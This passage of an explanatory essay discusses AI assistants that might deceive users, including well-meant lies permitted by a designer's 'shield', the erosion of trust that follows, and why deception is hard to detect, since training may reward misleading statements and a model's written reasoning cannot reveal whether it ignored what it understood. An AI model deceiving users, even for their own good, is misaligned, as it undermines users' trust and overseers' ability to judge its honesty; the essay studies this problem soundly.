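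A shield could allow for such judgments, because its designer chooses which propositions to protect. It could cover whether a robot is recording, for example, but not whether there will be a party on Saturday. However, Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's warning about the cumulative harm of well-meant lies. Placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust is likely to fall as patients learn that doctors prescribe placebos. A user who knows that her assistant may lie for her own good has less reason to believe it when it tells the truth.

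### Finding out what each side believes

Applying the causal definition to a conversation requires knowing what the listener would have done if she had known the truth. A program can compute this in the war game because the game's model includes the attacker's strategy. Nobody can rerun a real conversation with the same person and different knowledge, so a developer has to rely on a model of the listener. If that model is wrong, training can favor statements that mislead her even though the model predicts they won't. A rating from someone who sees only part of the work has a similar weakness.

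The developer also has to know the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues could give their evaluator a complete list of facts about the house because they had written the scenario. No such list exists for many questions people ask an assistant.

Testing what the assistant believes is somewhat easier, because a developer can run it many times with different information. If a model recommends a product after reading a good safety report and stops recommending it after reading a bad one, its behavior shows that it uses the information. But a model that recommends the product either way might have misunderstood the report, or might have understood it and ignored it. A developer can't tell which from the model's words, including any written reasoning. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes two people who make the same argument that the Earth is flat. One believes it and is honest, while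 the other believes the Earth is round and is deceptive.
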